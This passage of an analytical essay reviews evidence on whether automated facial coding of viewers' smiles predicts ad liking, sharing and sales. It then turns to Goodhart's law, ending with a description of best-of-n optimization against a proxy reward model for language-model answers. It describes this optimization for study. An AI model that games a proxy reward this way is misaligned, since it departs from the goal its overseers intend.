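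The second explanation is that viewers don't connect the pleasure with the brand. In conditioning, an animal or a person learns to connect a signal with something pleasant that follows it. Dogs, for example, learn that a bell means food much more readily when the bell comes first. Viewers could learn to connect a label with laughter in the same way if they see it before they laugh, whereas nothing pleasant follows a logo shown afterwards. This explains the order effect, but it doesn't obviously explain why too much laughter would do harm once the brand has appeared.

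Both could be at work, and attention may connect them. A viewer absorbed in a story may take in less of a brand that interrupts it at the end, while one who already knows whose ad it is can enjoy the rest without missing anything important. The inverted U may also be partly an order effect. If the funniest ads tend to save the brand for the end, their extra smiles will mostly be the kind that doesn't help the brand, and in a model that includes only total smiling, the amount will appear to be the problem.

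An experiment could separate these possibilities fairly cheaply. Researchers would randomly assign viewers to one of two versions of the same ad, with the logo either five seconds before the joke or five seconds after it. If smiles were the same but purchase intent differed, the order would be the cause. Varying the length of the joke as well would test for crowding out. Neither study altered ads this way, so the advice to show the brand early is plausible but unproven.

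### Smiles, wrinkled noses and sharing

Companies also want people to share their ads, since a shared ad reaches new viewers for free. For *Why Do Some Advertisements Get Shared More than Others?*, McDuff and Berger (2020) filmed 2,106 people in Germany, the United States, France, Britain and China. Each person watched ten ads from their own country, out of a total of 230, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to share each ad if they saw it on a site such as YouTube.

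For each of five facial movements, the researchers measured the share of frames in which the software detected it. They then estimated each movement's association with willingness to share, allowing for differences in sharing between people, ads and countries. Smiles had the strongest association, with a coefficient of 1.45. A person who smiled for 30% of an ad would rate her willingness to share about 0.44 points (roughly a tenth of the scale) higher than someone who never smiled. Brow furrows and lowered lip corners were associated with slightly lower willingness to share, with coefficients of −0.18 and −0.17.

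Wrinkled noses, which psychologists often associate with disgust, went with more sharing (0.22). They also went with less liking, so people may be willing to share some ads they dislike, which could include an ad about a blocked toilet. The usual valence rule scores a wrinkled nose as −1, which is right for an advertiser who wants people to like the ad but wrong for one who wants them to share it.

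McDuff and Berger suggest that sharing depends on arousal, or how stirred up people are. Disgust and joy are arousing, while sadness is not. Their data only partly fit this idea. Surprise is also arousing, but raised eyebrows, which they link to surprise, went with slightly less sharing, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. The result for wrinkled noses is also fragile. Its margin of error is so wide that it is barely statistically significant, and noses were wrinkled in only 0.45% of frames. Even a viewer who wrinkled her nose for a tenth of an ad would be expected to rate her willingness to share just 0.02 points higher, so this result is a poor reason to make disgusting ads.

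The link between smiling and sharing was much weaker in China, at 0.58, than in the United States and Britain, both at 1.54. This could be a cultural difference, but viewers in each country saw different ads, and only 20 of the 230 ads were Chinese. A company that used one formula worldwide to predict sharing from smiles would still risk overestimating how much viewers in China would share its ads.

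Late smiles counted a little more than early ones. McDuff and Berger compare this with other research in which the end of an experience influences people's judgment of it especially strongly. The same tendency might explain some of the order effect in the study by Teixeira and colleagues. Smiles after the brand appears usually come later in the ad than those before it, so they are fresher in people's minds when the survey begins.

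Willingness to share, like purchase intent, is a stated intention, and people can easily tick "very likely" for an ad they will never send to anyone. McDuff and Berger think these answers are a reasonable guide to real sharing, but they did not count any shares.

### What faces add to a questionnaire

All these studies film viewers and also ask them questions. A company that can ask people whether they enjoyed an ad needs facial coding only if their faces reveal something that their answers don't.

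In *Automatic facial coding predicts self-report of emotion, advertisement and brand effects*, Höfling and Alpers (2023) tested this in a German laboratory with 219 people, whose average age was 24. Each watched eight of 64 award-winning ads from the Cannes Lions advertising festival. Before and after the ads, they saw the brands' logos and rated how much they liked each brand and how likely they were to buy it. They also rated each ad and the emotions they had felt. The study therefore covers every step of the affect-transfer chain in the same people.

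The table gives the results for smiles at their strongest moment in each ad. The second column shows correlations across the 64 ads. The others show R², the share of the variation between answers that a statistical model accounts for. All the models also used the ad and the viewer's gender as inputs, so even the column for faces alone includes some variation unrelated to faces.

| What viewers reported | Correlation with peak smile | R², faces only | R², earlier ratings only | R², both |
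|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy during the ad | 0.72 | 0.373 | – | – |
| Liking for the ad | 0.39 | 0.247 | 0.445 | 0.457 |
| Change in liking for the brand | 0.16 | 0.064 | 0.141 | 0.146 |
| Change in purchase intent | 0.05 | 0.034 | 0.262 | 0.263 |

Smiles correlated strongly with how joyful people found an ad, moderately with how much they liked it, and hardly at all with how much it made them want to buy. A chain of imperfect correlations would produce this pattern. In these data, the correlation was 0.72 between smiles and joy, 0.75 between joy and liking for the ad, 0.33 between liking for the ad and the change in liking for the brand, and 0.63 between that change and the change in purchase intent. If each step worked only through the one before it, the correlation between smiles and the change in purchase intent would be the product of these four, or about 0.11. Sixty-four ads are too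 few to distinguish this from the observed 0.05, or to rule out a somewhat stronger relationship.

The last two columns show that adding 12 facial movements to people's ratings hardly improved the model. The biggest gain for any outcome was 0.013, for purchase intent, when the researchers used average instead of peak movements. They also calculated two standard measures that penalise a model for each extra predictor, and both got worse in every case when the facial movements were added to the ratings.

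Höfling and Alpers nevertheless conclude that facial expressions add something beyond self-report, because some individual movements remained statistically significant alongside the ratings. For example, a dimpling of the cheeks that some psychologists associate with contempt went with lower purchase intent. But they tested both the average and the peak of 12 movements for each outcome, and with 24 tests, about one should look significant by chance. The dimpling result was stronger than chance would usually produce, though it appeared only for the average. It is reasonable to look for it in another study, but a company that already has a good questionnaire would gain almost nothing from the facial scores in this one.

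Unlike the earlier studies, Höfling and Alpers found no detectable relationship, linear or curved, between smiling and purchase intent. They suggest that the earlier studies found one because those studies measured intent only after the ads, when answers mostly reflect what people already thought of the brand. This can't be the whole explanation, since McDuff and colleagues also measured the change in intent from before to after the ads. A more likely reason is that Höfling and Alpers summarised each face by its average and peak over the whole ad, regardless of when the brand appeared. If only smiles after the brand appears increase purchase intent, combining them with other smiles would hide much of their effect.

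The findings on liking also conflict. Across the 64 award-winning ads, the correlation between liking for the ad and the change in purchase intent was 0.43, far higher than the 0.069 that McDuff and colleagues found. The two studies used different ads, brands and viewers, and it is unclear which of these explains the gap. An advertiser can't safely assume either that a popular ad will sell or that popularity is irrelevant.

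The newest test uses the moment-to-moment detail that a final questionnaire can't provide, and replaces stated intentions with choices. Karapanagiotis, Krause and Krick (2026), in *Face reading technology*, showed people either video ads or posters for six kinds of sweets while software recorded their expressions five times a second. Participants then answered a detailed survey, including several questions on how much they liked each product and whether they would buy it. Next, they compared every pair of products, with three seconds each time to click on the one they preferred. Finally, they chose one of the six to take home. Of the 95 people with complete data, 48 had watched the videos.

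A simple model using only survey answers about the ads and products predicted 79% of the choices between pairs. Among people who had watched videos, accuracy was 82% whether the model also used emotions read from their faces or emotions they reported themselves. The 79% comes from the whole sample, including people who saw posters, so part of the three-point gain may reflect a difference between the video and poster groups. Three points amount to only about 22 of the 720 comparisons that 48 people can make.

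More flexible models, some of which could follow how expressions changed during an ad, did predict more accurately from facial data than from reported emotions. The advantage was three to five points for video ads and weaker for posters, which people saw for only three seconds. This is the best evidence so far that faces provide useful information that people don't report, and it fits the idea that this information lies in the timing of expressions. But the sample is small, and flexible models can find patterns in a few dozen people that don't recur in other samples.

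The simple model gives little support for predicting choices by counting smiles. Happiness helped to predict choices when people reported it, but not to a statistically significant degree when the software read it from their faces. People were more likely to choose a product if they looked surprised during its ad, and more likely to reject it if they looked afraid. They chose between free sweets minutes after seeing the ads, with no prices or rival brands to compare.

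## Whether facial responses predict sales

A few studies have compared viewers' facial responses with sales records instead of stated intentions or choices between free sweets. Companies keep such records private, so nearly all of these studies involve a firm that sells measurements of viewers' reactions or an advertiser that buys them.

An ad's effect on sales is hard to measure. Sales of a chocolate bar may rise during a campaign because of the ad, a price cut or the approach of Christmas. Researchers therefore prefer to estimate sales lift, which is how much more people who saw an ad bought than similar people who did not. If 6% of the households that saw a dog-food ad bought the brand, against 5% of similar households that missed it, the lift is 20%. The estimate usually comes from single-source data, which link the ads a household saw to what it bought. It is still imperfect, because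 households that saw the ad may watch more programmes about animals and own more dogs.

The people on camera are normally not the people whose purchases appear in the sales records, so researchers reduce all the faces recorded for an ad to a few numbers and compare these with the ad's single sales figure. A study with 20,000 viewers and 100 ads therefore has only 100 cases for testing whether faces predict sales. Adding viewers only makes each ad's facial score more precise.

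### Three studies of ads from Mars

Mars, the maker of M&M's, supplied the ads and sales figures for three of the main studies. It had made two funny chocolate ads and wanted to know why only one raised sales, according to *MARS Marketing improved accuracy of purchase intent in marketing research by 8%*, a Best Practice AI case study that quotes the first of these studies.

Its first partner was Affectiva. Affectiva's own summary, *Do Emotions in Advertising Drive Sales?* (2013), reports that 1,153 people in four countries watched 115 ads for 70 brands, which produced over 11,000 face videos. An abstract of the same study by Kodra, El Kaliouby and colleagues (2013) lists 140 ads, so the researchers may have dropped some.

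According to Researchscape's *Do Emotions in Advertising Drive Sales*, an account of the conference talk, the two companies judged each ad by comparing sales in the four weeks before it aired with sales in the four weeks while it ran. They counted 54 good ads, 25 neutral ones and 36 bad ones. The comparison did not include a group of people who hadn't seen the ad, so holiday shopping could make a campaign that began in late November look successful.

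Facial coding correctly predicted an ad's sales performance about 75% of the time, compared with 69% for survey answers, and combining them did better than either alone. Affectiva puts the gain from adding facial coding to surveys at 8%. Calling every ad good would have been correct for about 60% of the ads that were clearly good or bad. With roughly 100 ads, the six-point lead of facial coding over surveys is a difference of about six ads. Mars had also picked ads with clear sales results, as Best Practice AI notes, and these are easier to classify than a typical new ad.

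In *Behavioral cues help predict impact of advertising on future sales* (2017), Szirtes, Orozco and colleagues at Affectiva's rival Realeyes called the results of the 2013 study mixed. They wrote that facial responses predicted sales better than surveys only when the 2013 researchers left out the average ads, and that combining the two brought no significant improvement. This doesn't contradict Affectiva's 8% gain, since a gain of that size on so few ads could easily be luck.

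*Crowdsourcing affective responses for predicting media effectiveness*, McDuff's 2014 doctoral thesis, also reports success in predicting short-term sales. But Szirtes and colleagues say that the thesis used 163 ads and that its predictions were about as good as guessing when the data included all four product categories. With one category removed, they say, faces and surveys each reached moderate accuracy, and combining them was significantly better than using either alone. A model that works only without one of the four categories is hard to rely on, particularly if the researchers chose which one to remove after seeing the results.

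Realeyes then ran its own study with Mars. Five of its six authors worked for Realeyes, the European Union's research programme funded it, and Mars provided the sales figures. The study covers 147 ads for confectionery, other food, pet care and chewing gum, which aired in six countries between 2013 and 2015. Realeyes recruited 18,793 people who used the kind of product advertised, and kept 12,262 recordings of good enough quality, an average of 164 per ad. Mars compared the purchases of groups exposed and not exposed to each ad, and rated the ad's sales lift from 1 to 4. Szirtes and colleagues classed ads rated 3 or 4 as successes and the others as failures.

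Their software scored faces differently from Affectiva's. It estimated smiles, surprise, disgust and head position in every frame, then calculated how quickly each was changing. It cut each recording into two-second pieces and took a value near the fastest change in each piece. It then compared the last three or four seconds with the rest of the ad to get one number per viewer for each signal. The ad's score was a high percentile of these numbers across viewers, usually the 75th.

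An ad that makes people burst out laughing at the end would score well on this measure, while one that keeps them chuckling steadily throughout would score badly. The study therefore tests whether livelier faces at the end of an ad go with higher sales, not whether more smiling does.

The correlation with success was 0.31 for smiles, 0.32 for disgust, 0.29 for surprise and 0.26 for tilting the head. Szirtes and colleagues found the disgust result interesting but did not explain it. Perhaps a mild shock makes an ad memorable, or the software may have mistaken some laughter for disgust, since people can wrinkle their noses when they laugh. Either way, valence scores, which add smiles and subtract signs of disgust, could have cancelled out most of the useful information, because both were associated with higher sales to about the same degree in these data.

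The final model used each of the four signals separately to predict whether an ad would succeed, then added up the predictions as votes. It had a ROC AUC of 0.75 and classified 74% of the ads correctly. Calling every ad a failure would have been right 56% of the time. About a third of the ads were variants of one another, which could have made the task too easy, but the ROC AUC was still 0.73 when the researchers kept only one version of each.

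They also trained the model on all but one product category and tested it on the one left out, then did the same with countries. The table shows all four categories and the countries with the highest and lowest results. The fourth column gives the accuracy of calling every ad in the group a success, or every ad a failure, whichever is right more often.

| Ads left out of training | Failures and successes | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of one answer for all | ROC AUC |
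|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confectionery | 23 and 22 | 56% | 51% | 0.61 |
| Other food | 10 and 2 | 83% | 83% | 0.80 |
| Pet care | 36 and 21 | 83% | 63% | 0.83 |
| Chewing gum | 13 and 20 | 70% | 61% | 0.74 |
| Germany | 9 and 12 | 81% | 57% | 0.89 |
| Russia | 15 and 7 | 68% | 68% | 0.53 |

The model was clearly useful for pet care but barely useful for confectionery. Its accuracy for other food was 83%, but only two of the 12 ads succeeded, so predicting failure for every ad would have been just as accurate. The ROC AUC for Russia was only 0.53, but with 22 ads, a model with a true ROC AUC of 0.75 could score that low by chance.

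Szirtes and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.727 to 0.773 for the main result, which is too narrow. They calculated it by repeatedly splitting the same 147 ads into training and test sets, so it doesn't account for how the result might differ with other ads. A standard formula that does gives an interval of about 0.67 to 0.83. Even that interval may be too high, because the researchers chose surprise and disgust after finding them more informative about sales than other expressions, and the final seconds after finding that this weighting worked best. If they used all the ads to make these choices, the ads in the test sets had already influenced the model.

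Head movement also contributed some of the predictive power. When Szirtes and colleagues trained a standard program on facial expressions alone, the ROC AUC was 0.62 or 0.68, depending on how they tested it. Adding head movement raised it to 0.73 or 0.70. Features resembling those in McDuff's thesis, such as the average and peak of each expression, scored 0.50 or 0.58, little or no better than guessing. This was an approximation of Affectiva's method by a rival, Realeyes, which substituted some of its own detectors for the originals. The result still matches the poor results that Szirtes and colleagues attribute to the thesis, and it suggests that how expressions are summarized matters as much as the expressions themselves.

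For the third study, Mars paid a team that included academics, one of its own employees and the research company MediaScience. *What Makes a Television Commercial Sell?* (Bellman, Nenycz-Thiel and colleagues, 2017) used single-source sales data for about 100 Mars ads. The ads were for 20 brands, and over 1,000 people took part in the laboratory tests, according to WARC's *Mars tests TV ads with neuro tools*.

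The researchers measured smiles and heart rate. New Neuromarketing's *Predicting Advertising Sales With Biometrics* reports that they could separate successful from unsuccessful ads in 69% of cases, using five rules. An ad was likely to succeed if at least two of these were true:

- It uses humour.
- At least a fifth of the audience smiles for half of the ad or longer.
- The number of people smiling grows as the ad goes on.
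- More than a quarter of the audience smiles at the peaks and at the end.
- The humour has one of several listed themes, such as impersonation, repetition or sexual allusion.

The first and last rules concern the script, so an ad with a comic impersonation would pass even if nobody smiled. The 69% therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of facial coding alone. Of the humorous ads, 61% succeeded, compared with 39% of the others. Predicting success for every humorous ad and failure for the rest would have been right 61% of the time, without any facial data. The smile rules and the list of themes together improved on this by eight points, or about eight ads.

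Bellman's study and the Realeyes study used different measures, but both found that smiling towards the end of an ad was associated with sales. Ads often show the brand in their final seconds, so this also fits the earlier finding that smiles help purchase intent only after the brand has appeared. But Mars supplied the ads for both studies, so both results could reflect something unusual about how Mars makes ads. The studies were also connected through the research institute that employed most of Bellman's team, which helped Realeyes plan its data collection. New Neuromarketing points out that most of the products were cheap and bought with little thought, and doubts that humour would work as well for banks or insurers.

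### Nielsen's two evaluations

Unlike most vendors, the market-research company Nielsen sold several kinds of measurement and could compare them. In 2016 it announced the results of a five-month study with the television network CBS and Nielsen Catalina Solutions, which supplied single-source sales data. According to the Advertising Research Foundation (ARF), an industry body, the study tested over 900 people and nearly 60 ads for packaged goods.

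Nielsen reported that the relationship to sales was 9% for facial coding, 27% for biometrics (heart rate and the skin's response to sweating) and 62% for EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It reported up to 77% "explanatory power" for several measures combined.

It is unclear what the 9% measures. "Explanatory power" usually means the share of variation that a model accounts for. If it does here, the correlation is the square root of 0.09, or 0.30, which is almost the same as Realeyes's figure for smiles, and the two results agree. However, Daily Research News Online called the 9% a correlation, and a correlation of 0.09 would be very weak.

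The 62% for EEG may partly reflect the number of metrics Nielsen could choose from. Next TV's *CBS, Nielsen Put New Face on Ad Effectiveness* (2016) reports that these methods can generate hundreds of metrics for one ad. Suppose an analyst has 60 ads and 200 metrics that are unrelated to each other and to sales. By chance, the best metric will typically appear to explain about 13% of the variation in sales, which is more than the 9% for facial coding. A formula combining several of the best would appear to explain much more. The figures for EEG and for the combination of methods would be convincing only if Nielsen had tested its formula on ads that it hadn't used to build it. Facial coding probably offered fewer metrics, which could explain some of the gap between 9% and 62%.

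NielsenIQ, the consumer research business that Nielsen later split off, published a much less favourable evaluation of facial coding in 2022, based on over 2,000 ad tests, and stopped offering the method. Facial scores had poor test-retest reliability, so an ad tested twice could get very different scores. Their correlation with an EEG measure was 0.07. Their correlations with sales were 0.18 for positive expressions, −0.02 for negative ones and 0.04 for surprise.

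NielsenIQ sells EEG tests, so it benefits if customers think faces are uninformative. The low correlation with EEG is also weak evidence against facial coding. It indicates that the two methods measure different things, and finding out which is more useful requires comparing each with sales.

Poor reliability is a stronger objection, because an unreliable score can't have a strong correlation with anything. Suppose that the true correlation between an ad's average smile and its sales is 0.30, and that the scores from two separate panels have a correlation of 0.4 with each other. The correlation that researchers can expect to observe is then

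0.30 × √0.4 = 0.19

which is close to what NielsenIQ found for positive expressions. A facial coding firm could fairly reply that this is an argument for larger panels. If a panel of 30 people has a reliability of 0.4, the standard formula predicts a reliability of 0.77 for 150 people, and the expected correlation with sales rises to 0.26. Since so many viewers show no expression, a panel of 30 may give an analyst only about 15 faces to work with. Laboratories that fit people with electrodes tend to use small panels, while webcam firms can afford large ones.

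A larger panel won't make an expression predict sales if the two are unrelated, though. If the true correlation between negative expressions and sales is zero, for example, a panel of a thousand viewers will only give a more precise estimate of zero.

### How "75% accuracy" and "weak correlation" can both be true

Research Live reported the Realeyes result under the headline *Emotional measurement predicts sales lift with 75% accuracy*, which seems to contradict NielsenIQ's verdict. Connelly (2017), in *Mars identifies relationship between consumers' emotional response to ads and sales performance*, went further, relaying Realeyes's claim that Mars would now be able to tell whether an ad would result in sales. The figures behind these reports are closer to NielsenIQ's than the wording suggests.

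Part of the difference is chance. The next table gives an approximate 95% interval for each correlation, the range of true values that fit the result reasonably well. The NielsenIQ intervals assume 100 ads with sales figures, a typical number for this research.

| Measurement | Number of ads | Correlation with sales | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realeyes, smiles | 147 | 0.31 | 0.16 to 0.45 |
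| Realeyes, disgust | 147 | 0.32 | 0.17 to 0.46 |
| Realeyes, surprise | 147 | 0.29 | 0.13 to 0.43 |
| Nielsen 2016, if 9% is a share of variation | about 60 | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Nielsen 2016, if 9% is a correlation | about 60 | 0.09 | −0.17 to 0.34 |
| NielsenIQ 2022, positive expressions | 100 (assumed) | 0.18 | −0.02 to 0.36 |
| NielsenIQ 2022, negative expressions | 100 (assumed) | −0.02 | −0.22 to 0.18 |
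| NielsenIQ 2022, surprise | 100 (assumed) | 0.04 | −0.16 to 0.23 |

For smiles, NielsenIQ's correlation of 0.18 and Realeyes's 0.31 each fall within the other's interval. A true correlation of 0.2 or 0.25 could have produced both. If NielsenIQ had sales figures for 400 ads, its interval would shrink to about 0.08 to 0.27, which would exclude 0.31 but still overlap with Realeyes's interval.

The results for negative expressions are harder to reconcile, because the two intervals barely overlap. NielsenIQ's category may have mixed disgust with frowns and other expressions unrelated to sales. Realeyes also chose its signals because they were useful on these particular ads, and signals chosen this way tend to look weaker on new ads. I think another study should confirm the link between disgust and sales before any advertiser acts on it.

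The rest of the difference comes from how people report results. A correlation of 0.31 sounds weak because it means smiles account for only about 10% of the variation in success. If half of all ads succeed and the scores follow a bell curve, the same correlation is equivalent to a ROC AUC of 0.68, which sounds better. NielsenIQ's correlation of 0.18 is equivalent to an AUC of about 0.60.

Realeyes raised its ROC AUC from 0.68 to 0.75 by combining four signals. If the signals had correlations of about 0.3 with one another, their sum would have a correlation of about 0.43 with success, which is equivalent to an AUC of 0.75. The combined score would then account for 18% of the variation in success. Enthusiasts and sceptics could therefore quote different figures, 75% and 18%, for the same model.

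The choice of ads can also raise measured accuracy. A facial score that has a correlation of 0.31 with exact sales separates the better-selling half of ads from the worse-selling half with a ROC AUC of about 0.64. If researchers discard the middle half and compare only the best quarter with the worst, the AUC rises to about 0.72, although the score is no better. Affectiva's 2013 study benefited from this effect when Mars chose ads with clear results. An advertiser doesn't know whether a new ad belongs in the middle half, so the higher AUC may not apply to it.

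A test with 74% accuracy can be worth paying for. Suppose a company tests 100 ads, of which 44 would succeed, as in the Realeyes data, and the model is equally accurate for successes and failures. If the company runs only the ads that the model predicts will succeed, it will run about 33 of the successes and 15 of the failures. Of the ads it runs, 31% will fail, compared with 56% of all the ads tested. It will also reject 11 ads that would have sold well. The test is a reasonable filter for a company with many ads to choose from, but it doesn't reliably predict whether a particular ad will sell.

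More ads would settle most of these questions. Researchers need about 240 ads with sales figures, more than any of the Mars studies had, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true correlation of 0.18 from zero. They would need two studies of about 800 ads each to have the same chance of distinguishing 0.18 from 0.31.

### Comparison with surveys, heart rate and brain scans

Even if facial coding predicts sales weakly, it might still predict them better than any other available method. Venkatraman, Dimoka and colleagues (2015) made the most detailed comparison of other methods, with funding from the ARF and from companies that also supplied ads and sales data. They tested 37 television ads on 277 people, divided among surveys, a test of unconscious associations, eye tracking, biometrics, EEG and fMRI, a brain scan that tracks changes in blood oxygen. NYU Stern's *Research co-authored by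 Professors Masakazu Ishihara and Russell Winer is spotlighted* quotes a *Harvard Business Review* article that lists facial coding among the methods tested, but the paper names it as one the researchers left out.

For 26 of the ads, the researchers could estimate elasticity, the percentage by which sales change when advertising increases by 1%. Among the ads with a clear positive effect, the average was 0.14, so 10% more advertising raised sales by about 1.4%. Many of the estimates were rough. One ad for a financial company had an elasticity of 0.41 with a standard error of 0.27, so its true effect could have been zero or more than twice the estimate. Errors like these weaken the apparent link between sales and every kind of test, including facial coding, because even a perfect test can't predict them.

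Survey answers were by far the best predictors on their own. The researchers then added each of the other methods to the surveys in turn. Only fMRI improved the predictions significantly, while EEG and biometrics made no detectable difference. Adding fMRI raised the adjusted R², which corrects for the number of predictors, from 0.54 to 0.86. Most of the improvement came from activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region involved in wanting rewards.

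The fMRI result is promising but uncertain. The researchers estimated the model's 19 parameters from 26 ads, which left little data to check it against. The probability of such an improvement by chance was 0.011, which rises to just over the conventional limit of 0.05 after the usual correction for trying five methods. EEG's failure is equally uncertain, since only 29 people took that test and the researchers averaged each measure over the whole 30 seconds, which could hide a reaction to one scene. Still, the result does not support the 62% that Nielsen reported for EEG a year later.

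In this study, self-reports predicted market outcomes best when each method was used alone, and fMRI was useful when added to them. Later papers sometimes overstate the results for brain measures. Karapanagiotis and colleagues, for example, cite the study as evidence that fMRI and EEG link people's reactions to market outcomes more effectively than self-reports do.

The evidence on surveys is also inconsistent. Surveys were the best single method in Venkatraman and colleagues' study and had 69% accuracy in Affectiva's, but according to ARF's *What Makes a Television Commercial Sell?* (2017), a summary of the study by Bellman and colleagues, traditional survey measures offered no additional value. The products advertised may explain some of this. Venkatraman and colleagues tested ads for travel and financial services as well as consumer goods, and people may be better at predicting whether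 they will book a trip than whether they will pick up a packet of gum.

Heart rate was the best way to identify the weakest ads in the study by Bellman and colleagues, according to New Neuromarketing. The heart slows slightly when people pay attention, and weak ads held less attention, especially in their opening seconds. Attention did not distinguish fair ads from good or excellent ones. A company could therefore use heart rate to reject ads that hold little attention and use smiles to choose among the remaining funny ones, though no study here tested that combination on new ads.

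Buyers also can't assume that two vendors selling the same kind of test will agree. Varan, Lang and colleagues (2015), in *How reliable are neuromarketers' measures of advertising effectiveness*, analysed a trial the ARF had organised among vendors of such tests and found "no common truth" in their results. *How to Use Neuromeasures to Make Better Advertising Decisions* also warns that different software can give different answers. Even if Realeyes's final-seconds score predicts sales, that is therefore little evidence that another company's smile count does.

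Most of the published sales evidence dates from 2013 to 2017, and the software has improved since then. Better detectors would help most with faint or rare expressions such as disgust, and probably less with smiles, which the old software already detected fairly well and which firms average over many viewers. A 2026 review of automated facial coding in advertising by Karapanagiotis and colleagues found that studies still largely measured attitudes, recall and similar substitutes for sales. Companies such as Adverteyes, which trains its models on sales records, may have better internal evidence. They could test their models convincingly by publishing predictions for several hundred new ads before the campaigns began and comparing them with sales afterwards.

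## What happens when content is chosen or changed to raise the score

A model that passed such a test would have shown that it can predict sales. Advertisers buy predictions to act on them, through selection or production. In selection, they test several finished ads and run the highest-scoring one. In production, they edit an ad or write a new one to get a higher score.

A score that is useful for choosing among existing content can fail as a target for producing it. Suppose the better restaurants in a town tend to have fuller car parks. A visitor who picks the fullest car park will probably eat slightly better than one who picks at random, but an owner who fills his car park with rented cars doesn't improve the food.

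The studies of facial coding and sales tested how well responses to existing ads predicted sales. They give some support for using facial coding scores to choose between ads, but very little for making or changing ads to raise those scores.

### Choosing the best of several ads

The correlation between score and sales determines how much selection can gain. Suppose both follow bell curves, and measure each in standard deviations (one standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). If the correlation is r, ads that score one standard deviation above average will sell, on average, r standard deviations above it. The top scorer among n ads should therefore beat the average ad by

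r × (expected highest score among n ads)

The highest score among ten ads is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. At the correlation of 0.18 that NielsenIQ found between positive expressions and sales, choosing that ad would raise expected sales by 0.18 × 1.54, or 0.28 standard deviations. With a perfect correlation, the gain would be 1.54 standard deviations.

| Ads tested | Gain with a perfect measure | Gain if r = 0.31 | Gain if r = 0.18 |
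|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

If a company's ads raise sales by 5% on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points, choosing the top scorer of ten ads raises the expected lift to about 6.1% if scores correlate with lift at r = 0.18. A perfect measure would raise it to 11.2%. In a large campaign, the extra point could easily pay for the tests, but perhaps not for making nine more ads. About 39% of the time, the top scorer will sell less than the average ad, compared with 50% for an ad picked at random.

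Choosing content by a weak score seldom does harm. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) consider a score that equals the true value plus an unrelated error. They prove that if the true value and the error both follow bell curves, a higher score always means a higher expected true value. Choosing by such a score may gain very little, but on average it is no worse than choosing at random.

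This changes if some errors are extreme. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are common enough, a higher score among the top scorers goes with a lower true value. For example, facial coding software might mistake an audience's singing along to a jingle for constant smiling. A set of ten ads probably contains no such case, but a set of 10,000 may contain several, and those ads will rank highest.

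Selection can also do harm if the score rewards something that competes with the goal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System*, a 2025 paper on ads at Pinterest, describes a system that learned to rank existing ads. In one test, its reward added the predicted chance of a click to the estimated revenue, with the same weights for every type of campaign. Ads that were engaging but earned less then tended to win, and overall revenue fell.

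Small gains are more typical. On the Chinese shopping site Taobao, *Creative4U* (2025) tested software that picks the most promising images from those an advertiser already has. Compared with an established method, the software raised the click rate by 2.4%, revenue per thousand views by 2.08% and the conversion rate by 0.96%.

Mars reports a much larger improvement from its own test, Agile Creative Expertise (ACE), which combines viewers' facial reactions with their attention and how often they skip. In *Mars' ACE*, Larguinat (2023) says that about 40% of the company's content used to earn three or four stars out of four for its effect on sales, and that ACE raised this to more than 70%. If ACE's scores correlated with sales at 0.43, as Realeyes's combined score does, Mars would have needed to pick the best of about 15 candidates every time to achieve this by selection alone. It would have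 needed fewer if ACE is nearly 85% accurate, as Larguinat says. But he doesn't specify whether the later stars come from measured sales or from ACE's predictions. If they come from predictions, the rise shows only that Mars chose ads that ACE rated highly.

Mars also used ACE to choose a television ad for its cat food Sheba. Salo, Patilinet and Kalehoff, in *Mars and Realeyes Show 18% Sales Lift, Win I-COM Best AI Award*, report a sales lift of 18%, compared with 14% for the previous campaign. To judge ACE's choice, one would need to compare the selected ad with the candidates ACE ranked lower, not with an older campaign.

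### Why producing for the score is riskier

The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, originally argued that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

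Regressional Goodhart is the loss that comes from selecting by any imperfect measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest applicants are rarely the best players. Likewise, an ad with an unusually high facial score is probably good but also lucky, so its sales will tend to be lower than the score suggests. The selection table already includes this loss, which reduces the gain but doesn't reverse it.

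In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the score into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low when the wind exceeds the speed they were built for. Similarly, an advertiser who knows how sales vary among ads that make people smile 5% to 20% of the time knows little about how an ad that makes them smile 60% of the time would affect sales, since it might leave no time to mention the product.

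Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes a measure without changing what it is meant to track. People may smile at an ad for a chocolate bar because they have loved the bar since childhood, and buy it for the same reason. Adding a laughing baby to the ad would draw more smiles without strengthening that attachment.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding cobras. An advertising agency whose fee depends on a facial score has a similar incentive. If it knows that the client's software gives extra weight to an ad's last four seconds, it can try to raise the score by showing a puppy then.

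When a client chooses among a few ordinary ads, the main problem is regressional Goodhart, because a small set contains few extremes and nobody has altered the ads to suit the score. This no longer holds if the ads' makers know how the client will choose. Producing an ad can involve all four Goodhart problems, since an editor can keep changing it until the score rises, whatever the reason for the rise.

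Editing can still improve an ad if it fixes the cause of a poor reaction. If confusion caused the drop in valence during the Clear shampoo ad, the clearer story could have raised both the score and sales. A joke added at that point in the ad might have raised the score just as much while leaving viewers confused.

### How far optimization can go before it backfires

Gao and colleagues measured how increasing optimization affects AI-written answers. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and called its scores the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences between pairs of answers, to use as proxies. A language model then wrote n answers to each question, and the researchers kept the one that the proxy scored highest. This is selection, but the language model can supply unlimited answers, so with a large n it approaches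 production.

They described the strength of the selection by d, the square root of a standard measure of how much the chosen answers differ from the model's usual ones. For the best of n answers,

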